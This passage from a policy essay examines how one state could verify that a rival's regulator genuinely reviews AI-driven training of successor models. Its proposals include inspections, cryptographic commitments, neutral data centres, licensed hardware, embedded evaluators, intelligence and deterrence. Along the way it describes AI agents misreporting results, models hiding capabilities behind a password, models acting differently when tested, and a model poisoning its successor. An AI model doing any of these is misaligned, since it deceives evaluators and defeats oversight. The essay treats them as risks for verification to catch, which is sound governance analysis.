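Inspectors would also need rare skills. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that an AI inspector would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, while a chemical inspector often only has to establish whether a substance is present. They put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and OPCW at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and say senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

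### What A would declare

No state has declared its approvals of training runs, so the contents of such a declaration still have to be designed. It should let B test each of the four questions, from whether developers submitted every run to whether they obeyed the regulator's decision.

| Entry | What A would state | What inspectors could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Applicant, date, number of agents, what they may do, computing required | The company's own copy, its internal plans, its messages to the regulator |
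| Evaluation results | Tests, testers and scores, including failed and repeated attempts | Test logs, computing bills, separate interviews with the testers |
| Decision | Outcome, reviewers, reasons, any intervention by a minister | The case file, interviews with reviewers, including any who objected |
| Conditions | Limits on the agents, human sign-offs, pauses | Training logs, sign-off records, power records |
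| Hardware assigned | Sites and serial numbers, and how the company will use the chips if the regulator refuses | Chip counts, workload logs, repeats of sampled work |

The last entry would make refusals much easier to check. A can't easily prove that a refused run did not happen, but it can say what the company's chips and staff will do instead. Inspectors can test a claim like "These 20,000 chips will answer customers' queries from 5 March" because it is a positive claim about a known place.

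A could give B cryptographic commitments to most of the documents, rather than the documents themselves, and reveal a document only when B challenged its entry.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes inspecting AI developers through interviews, audits of documents and training transcripts, and possibly code reviews. It also suggests interviewing employees regularly, because a determined government could otherwise keep a whistleblower from reaching the inspectors.

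The chemical treaty's rules would need changes for data centres. A host allowed to log off its computers could hide the evidence inspectors came to see. Five days is enough time to delete a model or copy it elsewhere. The treaty also bars inspectors from searching people or private cars leaving the site. That makes sense when the contraband is a tank of nerve agent, but it would let someone carry out a model on a hard drive.

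### The fullest draft for AI

MIRI's technical governance team has written a complete treaty text that covers some of these points, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require permission for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Before a run that needs permission, the state would report all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. An international technical body would review this material under supervision, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing.

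This is stricter than A and B's promise, and it largely prevents rubber-stamping because B's own inspector would have to sign A's approval. But A would have to open its training methods to its rival's inspectors, and the ban would rule out most frontier successor training.

The inspection rules would also suit a promise to review. Each state would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, update the register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. A state with a concern could demand an explanation within five days, half the time that the chemical treaty allows. If a challenge went ahead, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and until then, officials could search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country could face up to 20 challenges a year. States would also have to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

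The draft's weak point is how it decides whether to inspect. Its Executive Council would have to approve each challenge by consensus, and the council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues model their challenge on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty the accused state has no vote, and the inspection goes ahead unless 31 other council members vote to stop it.

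Other parts of the draft partly compensate for this. Inspectors would already be present at declared data centres, each of the two powers would receive all the information the technical body collected, and a state with credible evidence of a violation could take "protective actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes. A veto would also look suspicious, as North Korea's refusal did. But B would still have to choose between living with its suspicion and responding drastically, and challenge inspections are supposed to spare states that choice. It would be better for A and B to exempt a fixed number of inspections each year from any vote, as New START did.

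The council's members would also pay for the inspectorate, so at first the money would come from the two states with the most to hide. Either could disrupt inspections by not paying. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid, and might have to pause its work in Syria.

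### Challenging a refusal

Suppose A and B adopt the draft's deadlines and a quota that nobody can veto. On 4 March, A declares that its regulator has refused a company's plan to have 3,000 agents train a successor on 20,000 chips at a named data centre. A also declares that 500 of the chips will be used to update a customer-service model, under a separate approval, and the rest to answer customers' queries.

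By the end of April, B has doubts. Infrared satellite images show that the data centre gives off as much heat at 4 a.m. as at noon, although queries should fall when the company's customers are asleep. A former employee, now abroad, says that the successor team still exists under another name.

On 2 May, B asks about the heat without mentioning the employee. A answers on 7 May that the company runs large overnight jobs for foreign clients, which could be true. On 8 May, B uses one of its quota inspections and names the data centre, the company's headquarters and the regulator's archive together, because a visit to one would warn the others. A must now preserve every log at all three sites.

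The teams enter on 9 May. They have agreed with A to check only whether these chips have trained anything beyond the declared update since 4 March. A hides the model's weights and the contents of customers' queries, but it may not switch off the machines or withhold the records of their activity.

At the data centre, the inspectors check the chips' serial numbers against the register and find every chip in place. They then pick 200 chips at random and read the records of their sealed power sensors, a technology that so far exists only in the laboratory. If A's declaration were true, about five of the 200 would have been training. The inspectors find that 60 had been training since 10 March, which suggests about 6,000 across the data centre. In 60 days at 40% utilisation, that many chips could have done 1.2 × 10^25 operations, more than enough for a serious training run.

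A says that the update turned out to be bigger than planned, so the inspectors at the archive open both files. The refusal took seven weeks, and its file contains test logs, two written objections to the plan and the reviewers' reasons. The approval of the update took one day, and its file contains a form. Company records at headquarters show that the "update" has the same staff and list of experiments as the refused plan. The reviewers who wrote the refusal, interviewed separately, say nobody showed them the second application.

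A also keeps the team out of an adjoining hall, which it says is used for military work, and offers a year of power readings instead. The readings look like ordinary computing, but the inspectors can't confirm that they come from that hall.

The report finds that the regulator properly reviewed and refused the first application, that the company carried out the plan anyway under a second approval granted without any assessment, and that the adjoining hall remains unexplained. It does not establish whether a minister arranged the second approval or one official signed it carelessly.

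If the sensors had shown overnight jobs for foreign clients, B would have used up an inspection and perhaps led A to look for an informant. If the company had moved the run to a site B didn't know about, B could not have told the inspectors where to go. Even in this case, the run had a two-month head start, so the successor may already exist, and somebody could have carried out a copy before the inspectors arrived. The agreement would therefore also need rules for any model that a company trains in breach of a refusal.

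## Repeating the review where both states can trust it

State B's auditors can find out whether State A's regulator tested a company's agents, and B's inspectors can find out whether the company obeyed the regulator's decision. Neither group can easily tell whether the test results were right. The surest way to check a test is to run it again on the same model. If the second score is very different, B has evidence about the assessment that doesn't depend on what A's officials wrote or remember.

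But A will not hand its best model to B. B will not want to reveal its best tests either, because A's companies could train their models to pass them. The two states would have to run B's tests on A's model somewhere that lets both learn the result and little else.

### One application, reviewed twice

Suppose a company in A applies on 1 June to have 2,000 copies of its newest model design and train a successor. A and B have agreed to allow this only if the agents misreport their results in at most 5% of test experiments. A's regulator runs 400 test experiments, finds misreporting in eight of them (2%), and approves the application on 20 July. The agreement lets B have a few approvals repeated each year, and B picks this one.

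The preparations begin long before B's choice. In the scheme that Harack and colleagues describe, the company trains the model in a data centre that both states have inspected. Equipment there makes cryptographic commitments to the code, the data, the training records and the finished weights, and sends these commitments to B. They can come from devices that record the traffic between machines or from chips with confidential computing. This feature hides data from everyone, including the machine's owner, while the chip works on it, and lets the chip prove which code it ran.

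This would prevent later changes to the record of what the company did, and A and B would need to protect the record of the regulator's work in the same way. By 20 July, before it knew whether B would pick the application, the regulator would commit to its 400 tests, the agents' answers, the scores, its reasons and its decision.

In August, the company and the regulator each send encrypted copies of their files to a neutral data centre. A third country or an international body runs the building, and nothing goes in or out unless both states agree. The machines inside decrypt the files, recompute the commitments and compare them with the ones B already holds. If the company has substituted a better-behaved model, the commitments will not match. The machines then run the agreed tests, send the scores to both states and delete everything else.

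Harack and colleagues call the ideal version verifiable confidential computing. With it, A could keep all its computing secret and still prove exactly and completely what it had done.

### What the second review could show

The machines can check the regulator's 400 recorded answers against the model, using the kind of matching that Karvonen and colleagues tested on ordinary inference. Nobody can work out what a model would write in 400 long experiments without running it, so a match would show that somebody ran the tests. It would not show that the regulator ran them, because the company could have done so and sent the answers to a regulator that never read them.

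The machines can also rerun the regulator's tests. If the original figure was fair, the agents should again misreport in about eight of the 400. If they misreport in 40, the regulator may have repeated the tests until it got a good score and recorded only that score, much as the models in Epoch's experiment did with their training runs.

B then adds 400 tests that A has never seen, and the agents misreport in 44 of them (11%). If the two sets of tests were equally hard, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 100,000 comparisons. But B's tests may be harder. If the regulator's own tests still give about 2%, the regulator was probably honest but used tests that were too easy, and B should ask for better tests before it accuses anyone of cheating. B could hardly tell weak tests from cheating by reading the paperwork.

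A sound application would pass the second review even if nobody in A had read it, so B would still need auditors to detect rubber-stamping. But B might worry less about rubber-stamping, because an application that passes B's own tests meets B's standard regardless of what A's reviewers did.

The prospect of a second review should also make A's regulator more careful. Harack and colleagues similarly suggest that a domestic regulator publicly certify each training algorithm, so that a later international finding against the algorithm would also damage the regulator's credibility.

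### Who checks the tests?

B could use its hidden tests to spy on A. Harack and colleagues give the example of a test that reveals whether A's model can recognise a particular camouflage pattern, which might expose a weakness in A's armed forces. In a review of successor training, B could write an "honesty test" whose score depends on whether the model knows a certain training technique.

A can read the test program before it runs and refuse to run it, but A can't see B's questions. If A brings in its own software to check them, B will want to check that software, and so on without end.

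One protection is to let very little information leave the building, such as only the total number of failures. A total between 0 and 400 carries less than nine bits of information, or less than nine yes-or-no answers. That is too little to copy a model, but it could reveal the answers to a few well-chosen questions, and the leaks would add up over many reviews.

Harack and colleagues suggest several remedies, though they do not claim to have solved the problem. Experts from neutral countries could see more of the hidden material than either rival. The machines could also swap B's questions for public ones and check that the program still behaves as B said it would. A could keep its right to refuse tests, but if it refused a plainly harmless one, other states might conclude that it was hiding something.

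### Models that hide what they can do

The company could train its model to perform badly unless the user enters a password. The commitments would not help, because the neutral data centre would have the right model and lack only the password. B might then conclude that the agents were too weak to build a dangerous successor.

The machines could search for such a trick in the training code and data, which the company has also committed to. Harack and colleagues expect automated tools to catch the obvious attempts but are unsure about the rest. Another check is to train small models with the same code and predict from them how capable the full-sized model should be. If it scored far below the prediction, B would have reason to suspect that some of its capabilities were hidden.

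A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, even if nobody trained it to. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one of three reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. Another is that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, for instance if the model tries to poison its successor. In the application above, the agents might report honestly in 400 short experiments and behave differently during three months of real work.

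Scher and Thiergart divide certifying an evaluation into three parts: testing the right model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and having tests that work. Commitments largely address the first, and confidential computing helps with the second. But they warn that the science of evaluation is so immature that many important properties may remain impossible to verify even if engineers solve the first two problems. If so, A and B could agree on a score and still not know whether the agents were safe.

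### What the machines could not repeat

Software can check a rule about the share of misreported experiments, but not easily a condition such as "experienced staff must supervise the agents and be free to stop them". The remaining reason on Apollo Research's list is that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself.

Human assessors working inside the neutral data centre could handle some of these questions. In one version, they would examine the material and send out a single bit for each judgement, compliant or not, perhaps with a flag that both states could see from outside. Because an assessor's memory can't be wiped like a computer's, Harack and colleagues consider banning assessors from working for any state or leading AI company for some years. They also consider a more extreme version, in which assessors would live in an isolated facility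 for years, but think it would be unworkable in most cases.

Internet access is a harder problem. Agents that develop a model will probably want to search for papers, download software and use outside services. Harack and colleagues say their scheme alone can't verify work that uses the internet, because the agents could smuggle data in or out. The online material may also have changed by the time anyone repeats the review. A's regulator could make the agents work offline, as Epoch did in its test, but the company would probably object that this made them less useful.

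### Making approval a condition of training

In the example, the agents could start work on 20 July, weeks before B had its result. To prevent this, A and B could use hardware that runs at full capacity only with a valid digital licence. Intel already sells some processors with features that customers unlock by licence.

The company would submit its training plan to the neutral data centre, and a licence for that plan would unlock the chips only after the plan passed. The licence would expire unless the company renewed it. For each renewal, the hardware would have to answer a new challenge using its own secret key, so the company could not collect renewals in advance. A late renewal might mean tampering, but AI chips often fail, so B would need other evidence before concluding that.

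The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a simpler arrangement that would not need new chips. Developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and computing providers would check the notification before granting access. The board considers this technically feasible. The arrangement would be of little use against a company that owned its data centres, or if A's government told the providers to skip the check.

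With hardware licences, the balance of power depends on who can issue them.

| Arrangement | What B gains | What A gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A issues the licences and B sees each one | Proof that A authorised every licensed run | Secrecy about when it authorises runs; it could leave the agreement and keep using its chips |
| B issues the licences | The power to stop a run before it starts | Control over its own chips, which B could withhold in an unrelated dispute |
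| Several parties issue licences with shared keys | A cannot issue a licence alone | Some control, depending on how many parties must agree |
| Each state puts its own lock on the finished model | Time to repeat the review before the company can use the model | The model itself, if the dispute never ends |

Shared keys rely on a method called secret sharing. Suppose the licensing key is the number 7. A computer draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7 and gives one point on it to each of three parties. A learns that the line's height is 11 at position 1, B that it is 15 at position 2, and a neutral country that it is 19 at position 3. Any two of them can reconstruct the line and find the 7, but a single point is compatible with every possible key. Real systems use far larger numbers, and some can sign a licence without bringing the whole key together.

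If any two of the three shares are enough, A cannot license a run alone and B cannot block one alone. If all three are required, each party has a veto, and an attacker could stop all future licences by destroying one party's share.

The double lock would apply after training, when the hardware would encrypt the successor with one key from each state. B would release its key once the model had passed the agreed tests, and the company could then use the model without B ever seeing inside it. The company would have spent a lot on training, so it would have a strong reason to resolve B's doubts quickly.

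All of these arrangements fail if A can open the hardware and change it undetected, so B would still need cameras, seals and inspectors in A's data centres.

### Parts without a whole

Nobody has built a complete system of this kind. Nvidia's H100 chips support confidential computing, but Nvidia did not design that feature to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks confidential computing is unlikely to withstand every attack a state could mount.

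The neutral data centre would be an unusually attractive target. In July 2025, Harack and colleagues wrote that experts believed no civilian AI data centre could resist a serious attack by a state with strong cyber forces. Cutting the building off from outside networks would help, but A and B would each still need signals from inside to know that the other has not tampered with anything. Each might also want the right to wipe the machines if somebody stormed the site. Harack and colleagues think construction could start immediately, but they regard the feasibility of such a centre as one of the main uncertainties in AI verification.

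According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, optimistic experts think new verification hardware could reach large-scale production in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while pessimistic experts think hardware good enough for rival states is impossible. States should not make a treaty depend on this technology before someone has demonstrated it.

A and B could demonstrate the process without involving secrets by putting a published model through all of it, planting a few faults, and seeing whether the second review found them. Harack and colleagues also recommend paying outsiders to look for flaws, and note that American and Soviet technical teams developed nuclear verification methods together during the Cold War.

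### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators already check some companies' assessments of their own models, usually on the companies' premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team was getting employee-like access. Six METR staff now have workspace and equipment at the company. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says that Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

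METR's November study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models shows how redaction can let readers see a review's main conclusions but not check most of the reasons for them. The study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, with about fifteen interviews and no payment from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Under the terms in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

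The access was still valuable. In a public report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in a confidential version, where it put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators. If A's regulator publishes a confident assessment and keeps a more doubtful one in its files, B will want somebody to have read both.

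METR (2026) had already done something closer to a second review when it published a review in May of Anthropic's own assessment of the risks from automated AI research. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the private evidence METR used, including five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR mainly checked Anthropic's argument, whereas the neutral data centre would also repeat the tests.

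OpenAI has taken on more evaluators but limits their access more tightly. On 16 November, it announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each evaluator has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

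Two of the projects resemble parts of B's task. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week, on-site review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. Transluce will be reviewing another organization's assessment, as B would. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo also secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which B should want for any evaluator it relies on.

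Good access does not guarantee that evaluators will influence decisions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies give evaluators too few resources or ignore their findings when making decisions.

### When the evaluator works for a rival

METR's staff see the secrets first, and Anthropic then decides what they may publish. That order would not work for officials from B, because once they had seen a training method, B would have it. A would have to redact the evidence before B's officials read it. If A removed as much as Anthropic did, the officials would have to take most of the evidence on trust, as METR's readers do.

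Those readers have some reason to trust METR, which has a reputation to protect and does not compete with Anthropic. A, however, would reasonably suspect B's officials of exaggerating faults or collecting secrets, and B would reasonably suspect any evaluator that A had picked. Anthropic and OpenAI can also end their arrangements with the present evaluators, and the public could only complain if they did. A treaty would therefore have to make it a violation for A to expel an evaluator.

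Showing sensitive technology to wary governments has a precedent. Microsoft and Huawei let governments examine source code in tightly controlled rooms, as Harack and colleagues note. But those governments mostly want to know whether a product is safe to buy, while B's companies want to build the same thing as A's companies.

A and B would probably have to divide the work. Evaluators from third countries, acceptable to both, could work inside A's regulator and A's leading companies to judge supervision and other matters that software can't test. B's own tests would run only in the neutral data centre, where B's officials would see the scores but not the model.

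## Relying on intelligence and leverage instead

Everything proposed so far requires State A's help. Sceptics expect A to refuse, or to cooperate only where it has nothing to hide. They propose that State B use its own satellites and spies to find out what A is doing, and use threats to stop it.

### Why sceptics would not wait

Their best argument is that verification could take too long to build. Anthropic itself conceded that earlier verification regimes took decades. Goldstein's assessment of Anthropic's proposal, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites the company's estimate that the length of task its models can reliably complete doubles about every four months. If that continued for the five years that Harack and colleagues allow for making rules on data-centre computing verifiable, models would go from completing a day's work to completing more than a century's. Trends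 like this rarely last so long, but even a few doublings could make a treaty's definitions obsolete. Goldstein also puts the growth in total AI computing at more than 300% a year since 2022, which means that most of the capacity in use at the end of a year was added during that year.

Cheating may also bring a larger advantage than it did under earlier treaties. A hundred hidden missiles would have changed little between two states that already had thousands, but a state whose AI builds better AI might turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that this affects which states would accept monitoring. Two states that expect the race to stay close can both gain from warning each other about large training runs. A state that expects to pull ahead for good has no reason to give its rival that warning, even if monitoring instruments improve.

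Sceptics also think that bad verification is worse than none. If auditors praised state A's regulator while a company in A used a hidden site to train a successor model that the regulator had refused to allow, state B would go on refusing such runs at home and might move its spies to other work. Without an agreement, B would have let its companies go ahead with such runs and kept its spies watching A. Nuclear inspections in Iraq gave the world this kind of false assurance before 1991.

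Recent diplomacy gives sceptics little reason to reconsider. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees little sign of an AI arms control agreement. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, thinks the risks will eventually require cooperation but sees little willingness in China to make and keep strong safety commitments. Before Trump and Xi's planned meeting in September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) noted that fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda. It advised readers not to rely on the two leaders, but not to rule them out either. Goldstein is partly sceptical but ends by supporting the attempt.

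### What B could see for itself

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, shows what a government might do instead. The report is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks. Stokes wants the United States to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading models, rehearse when and how it might stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. He also recommends diplomatic channels with China.

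B is trying to find out how a regulator behaves, which is harder than tracking inputs. Its national technical means, such as satellites and signals intelligence, would help with some parts of this task, and human sources would help with others.

| Source | What B could learn about A's regulator | What B would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Whether a data centre named in a refusal keeps growing or giving off heat | What the chips are doing, and whether anyone approved it |
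| Electricity data | Whether a site kept drawing full power during a pause that the regulator ordered | Whether permitted work used the power |
| Chip sales records | Whether a refused company kept buying chips, and whether the regulator has any for its own tests | Smuggled chips, and how buyers use the rest |
| Intercepted messages | Whether a minister told the agency to approve a run | Conversations in person, and messages that A staged |
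| Whistleblowers | Which applications nobody read, and which objections managers ignored | Anything outside their own office |
| Defectors | How reviewers really worked, including unwritten instructions | Whatever has changed since they left |

The first three sources mostly show whether companies obey the regulator, because a large data centre is hard to hide and its owner has to obtain chips and electricity. The regulator's reviews are harder to observe because they take place in offices, and satellite images can't show whether the people inside are testing agents or filling in forms.

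Intelligence could still expose a regulator that isn't equipped to do its job. Testing thousands of agents takes a lot of computing and people who know how to train models. If B found that the agency had hired only lawyers and had never bought or rented many chips, it could reasonably conclude that nobody there was testing anything. But finding the right staff and enough chips wouldn't show that the agency restricts training, since a well-equipped agency may still approve whatever the minister wants.

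To learn about that, B would need an insider to talk. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly ran a weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but Western governments did not grasp the programme's scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, fourteen years after the treaty took effect. Human sources can also lie. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball invented mobile germ-weapon laboratories, and the United States used the story to argue for invading Iraq in 2003.

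A regulator with a few dozen reviewers could probably trace a leak quickly, so potential whistleblowers would have good reason to keep quiet. B might also be unable to use what it learned. If it had intercepted the minister's call, it could lose the source by making a public accusation, and other governments would have to take its word for what the minister said.

Rivals would not be able to observe each other equally well. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones, where security is lax, although China's leading firms reveal some information by publishing their models. Former officials told a House committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to DiMolfetta's *Spies are targeting US AI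 labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

Fear can also distort what analysts conclude. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs showed that it had only a handful. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who say pacing American AI would let China win are making a similar mistake by misreading Beijing's capabilities. The missile gap supports both sides of the debate over relying on intelligence, since national intelligence helped create the error and later corrected it without Soviet help.

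### Trade as leverage

Evidence of cheating helps B little unless B can act on it. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not agree to pace AI development if the deal leaves it permanently in second place. They say the United States should therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries. Computing power is the obvious thing to restrict, because America's lead rests mainly on better access to it.

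Trade restrictions have practical advantages over most other threats. If B supplied chips to A every quarter, it could delay one shipment after one suspicious approval, then release it when A gave a good explanation. B would not need to prove a violation to anyone else. The arrangement could also help a signed deal last, because A would lose future shipments by cheating.

Restrictions give leverage only if the other state believes they will end if it complies. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes American technology controls as at a crossroads between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement. If Washington restricted chips regardless of what Beijing's regulator did, Beijing would get no relief by making the regulator stricter. If Washington had already relaxed the controls in exchange for something unrelated, it would have less to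 threaten with. The leverage also weakens as China makes more of its own chips.

Others want to keep trade out of safety talks. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) argues that existential risks must not become bargaining chips, and reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could be another attempt to contain the country. Trade penalties for a poor regulatory record would seem to confirm that suspicion. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) would also exclude export controls and limit talks to a modest exchange of technical practices. That might build some trust, but it would give B no way to respond if A's regulator approved everything.

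### Threatening to sabotage the run

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher form of leverage, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance before it succeeded, rather than retaliate afterward. The expectation of sabotage should discourage the rival from trying.

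MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) describes the threats as a ladder from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical strikes to wider hostilities. Hendrycks gives "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research" as an example of a red line, and expects such a project to take months and be visible to rivals. This is the extreme case of AI-driven successor training. B would not need to know whether A's regulator had approved the project, because B would threaten to wreck it either way.

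Stokes considers similar measures in a report quoted in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026). Stokes writes that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions" and suggests that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

MIRI doubts that a state could tell when a rival had crossed the red line, or enforce it. AI takes over research gradually, so a developer can approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. Sabotage would probably only delay the work, because engineers who discovered a corrupted training run could return to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In two tabletop exercises on the race to superintelligence, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other,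 but both kept going. To threaten more than a delay, B might have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would carry a much greater risk of war.

Poor security would make sabotage easier for B, but it would also help thieves. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that AI projects would need enough security to keep their models from non-state groups, but little enough that rival states could still watch and sabotage the projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) expects any such regime to be temporary because hardware and algorithms keep improving. It also warns of escalation, though it finds that an unrestrained race raises the same risk.

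Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that many of these complaints concern AI races in general. States would be tempted to attack a rival on the verge of superintelligence even without a written doctrine, and agreed steps of escalation would at least make their behaviour more predictable. They also do not think a red line has to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold.

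The reply works fairly well if a state openly rushes to build superintelligence, but less well if its regulator approves slightly too much each month, because no single approval would justify attacking a nuclear power.

### Unverifiable or unnecessary?

Sceptics often merge the claim that B cannot verify A's regulator with the claim that B does not need to. The first depends on what access and instruments B has, and the second on how badly B would suffer if A cheated. If B needs to verify the regulator but cannot, it is in serious danger, and pointing out the flaws in audits does not reduce that danger.

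The best support for the second claim comes from proposals to make cheating matter less. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose deterring conflict by making the American AI ecosystem more resilient without disrupting its progress. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Stokes, too, doubts that AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance. If B could recover after A got ahead, it could tolerate considerable doubt about A's regulator. But nobody has shown that a state could withstand a rival's superintelligence, and B would learn whether its preparations were adequate only after A had gained the lead.

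Threats support the second claim less well, because B has to know when to carry them out. A and B have promised to review successor training, not to ban it, so if B threatened every large run in A, it would be enforcing a ban that A never accepted. B could threaten only the runs that nobody had properly reviewed, but it would still need to know which those were, which is the original verification problem.

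### When the information is wrong

Those who favour cooperative verification reply that threats based on poor information can punish a compliant state or miss a cheating one. Arnold writes that if China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud service, American officials might suspect a rush to build superintelligence and begin sabotage. He adds that they might also miss a new algorithm or a more efficient way to learn from data, since neither shows up in a count of chips and data centres. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in this way in January 2025, when it released a strong model that had cost considerably less to develop than American ones.

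Suppose, for illustration, that A cheats in 10% of quarters, and that B's intelligence raises an alarm in 70% of those quarters and in 10% of the honest ones. Over 1,000 quarters, B would get 70 correct alarms and 90 false ones, and would miss 30 quarters of cheating. If B imposed trade restrictions after every alarm, more than half of them would punish A for a quarter in which it had kept its promise. A would also have less reason to keep its promise, because honesty would reduce its chance of punishment from 70% to 10%, not to zero.

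An inspection after each alarm would give an honest state a way to clear itself. If inspectors cleared up nine in ten false alarms and confirmed every correct one, B would punish A wrongly 9 times instead of 90. These inspections would not help with the 30 quarters in which no alarm sounded.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that deterrence works better with inspection, and present deterrence as a path towards verification. They argue that wary states will not rush to admit inspectors unless pressure gives them a reason to. MIRI finds this circular, because B would be threatening A over a red line that B could not monitor until A gave in. B could avoid some of the circularity by threatening A over something it can already observe, such as whether A has admitted B's auditors. B could tie chip shipments to that access, even though it may never be sure whether a review was sincere.

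The sceptics' argument about time also has an answer. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and computing records. The companies already keep most of these records, so nobody would have to invent anything first. Chipmakers' sales records, satellite images and electricity data would help reveal hidden projects. If either country refused access, the other could still use export controls or cyberattacks. The inspectors would also see what a company sent to its regulator and what the regulator sent back, which B could otherwise learn only from an intercept or a whistleblower.

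Choussat and Khoja acknowledge that the inspectors would see trade secrets, but think rival states can steal most of these anyway. Governments may disagree, because a company that suspects theft can improve its security, but under this plan it would have to keep letting the rival state's inspectors see its secrets.

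## Does compute accounting catch AI-driven successor training?

All five answers use chip counts to some extent, but their supporters disagree about how much State B can learn from the counts. If building a dangerous successor requires a training run too big to miss, B can watch State A's chips and worry much less about A's regulator. If a modest run is enough, or if the important work happens before the run starts, B will miss a good deal by metering chips and will have to find out whether A's reviewers catch it.

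### How big a frontier run is

The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Training compute for frontier language models has been growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If every developer followed that trend, their training runs would get easier to spot.

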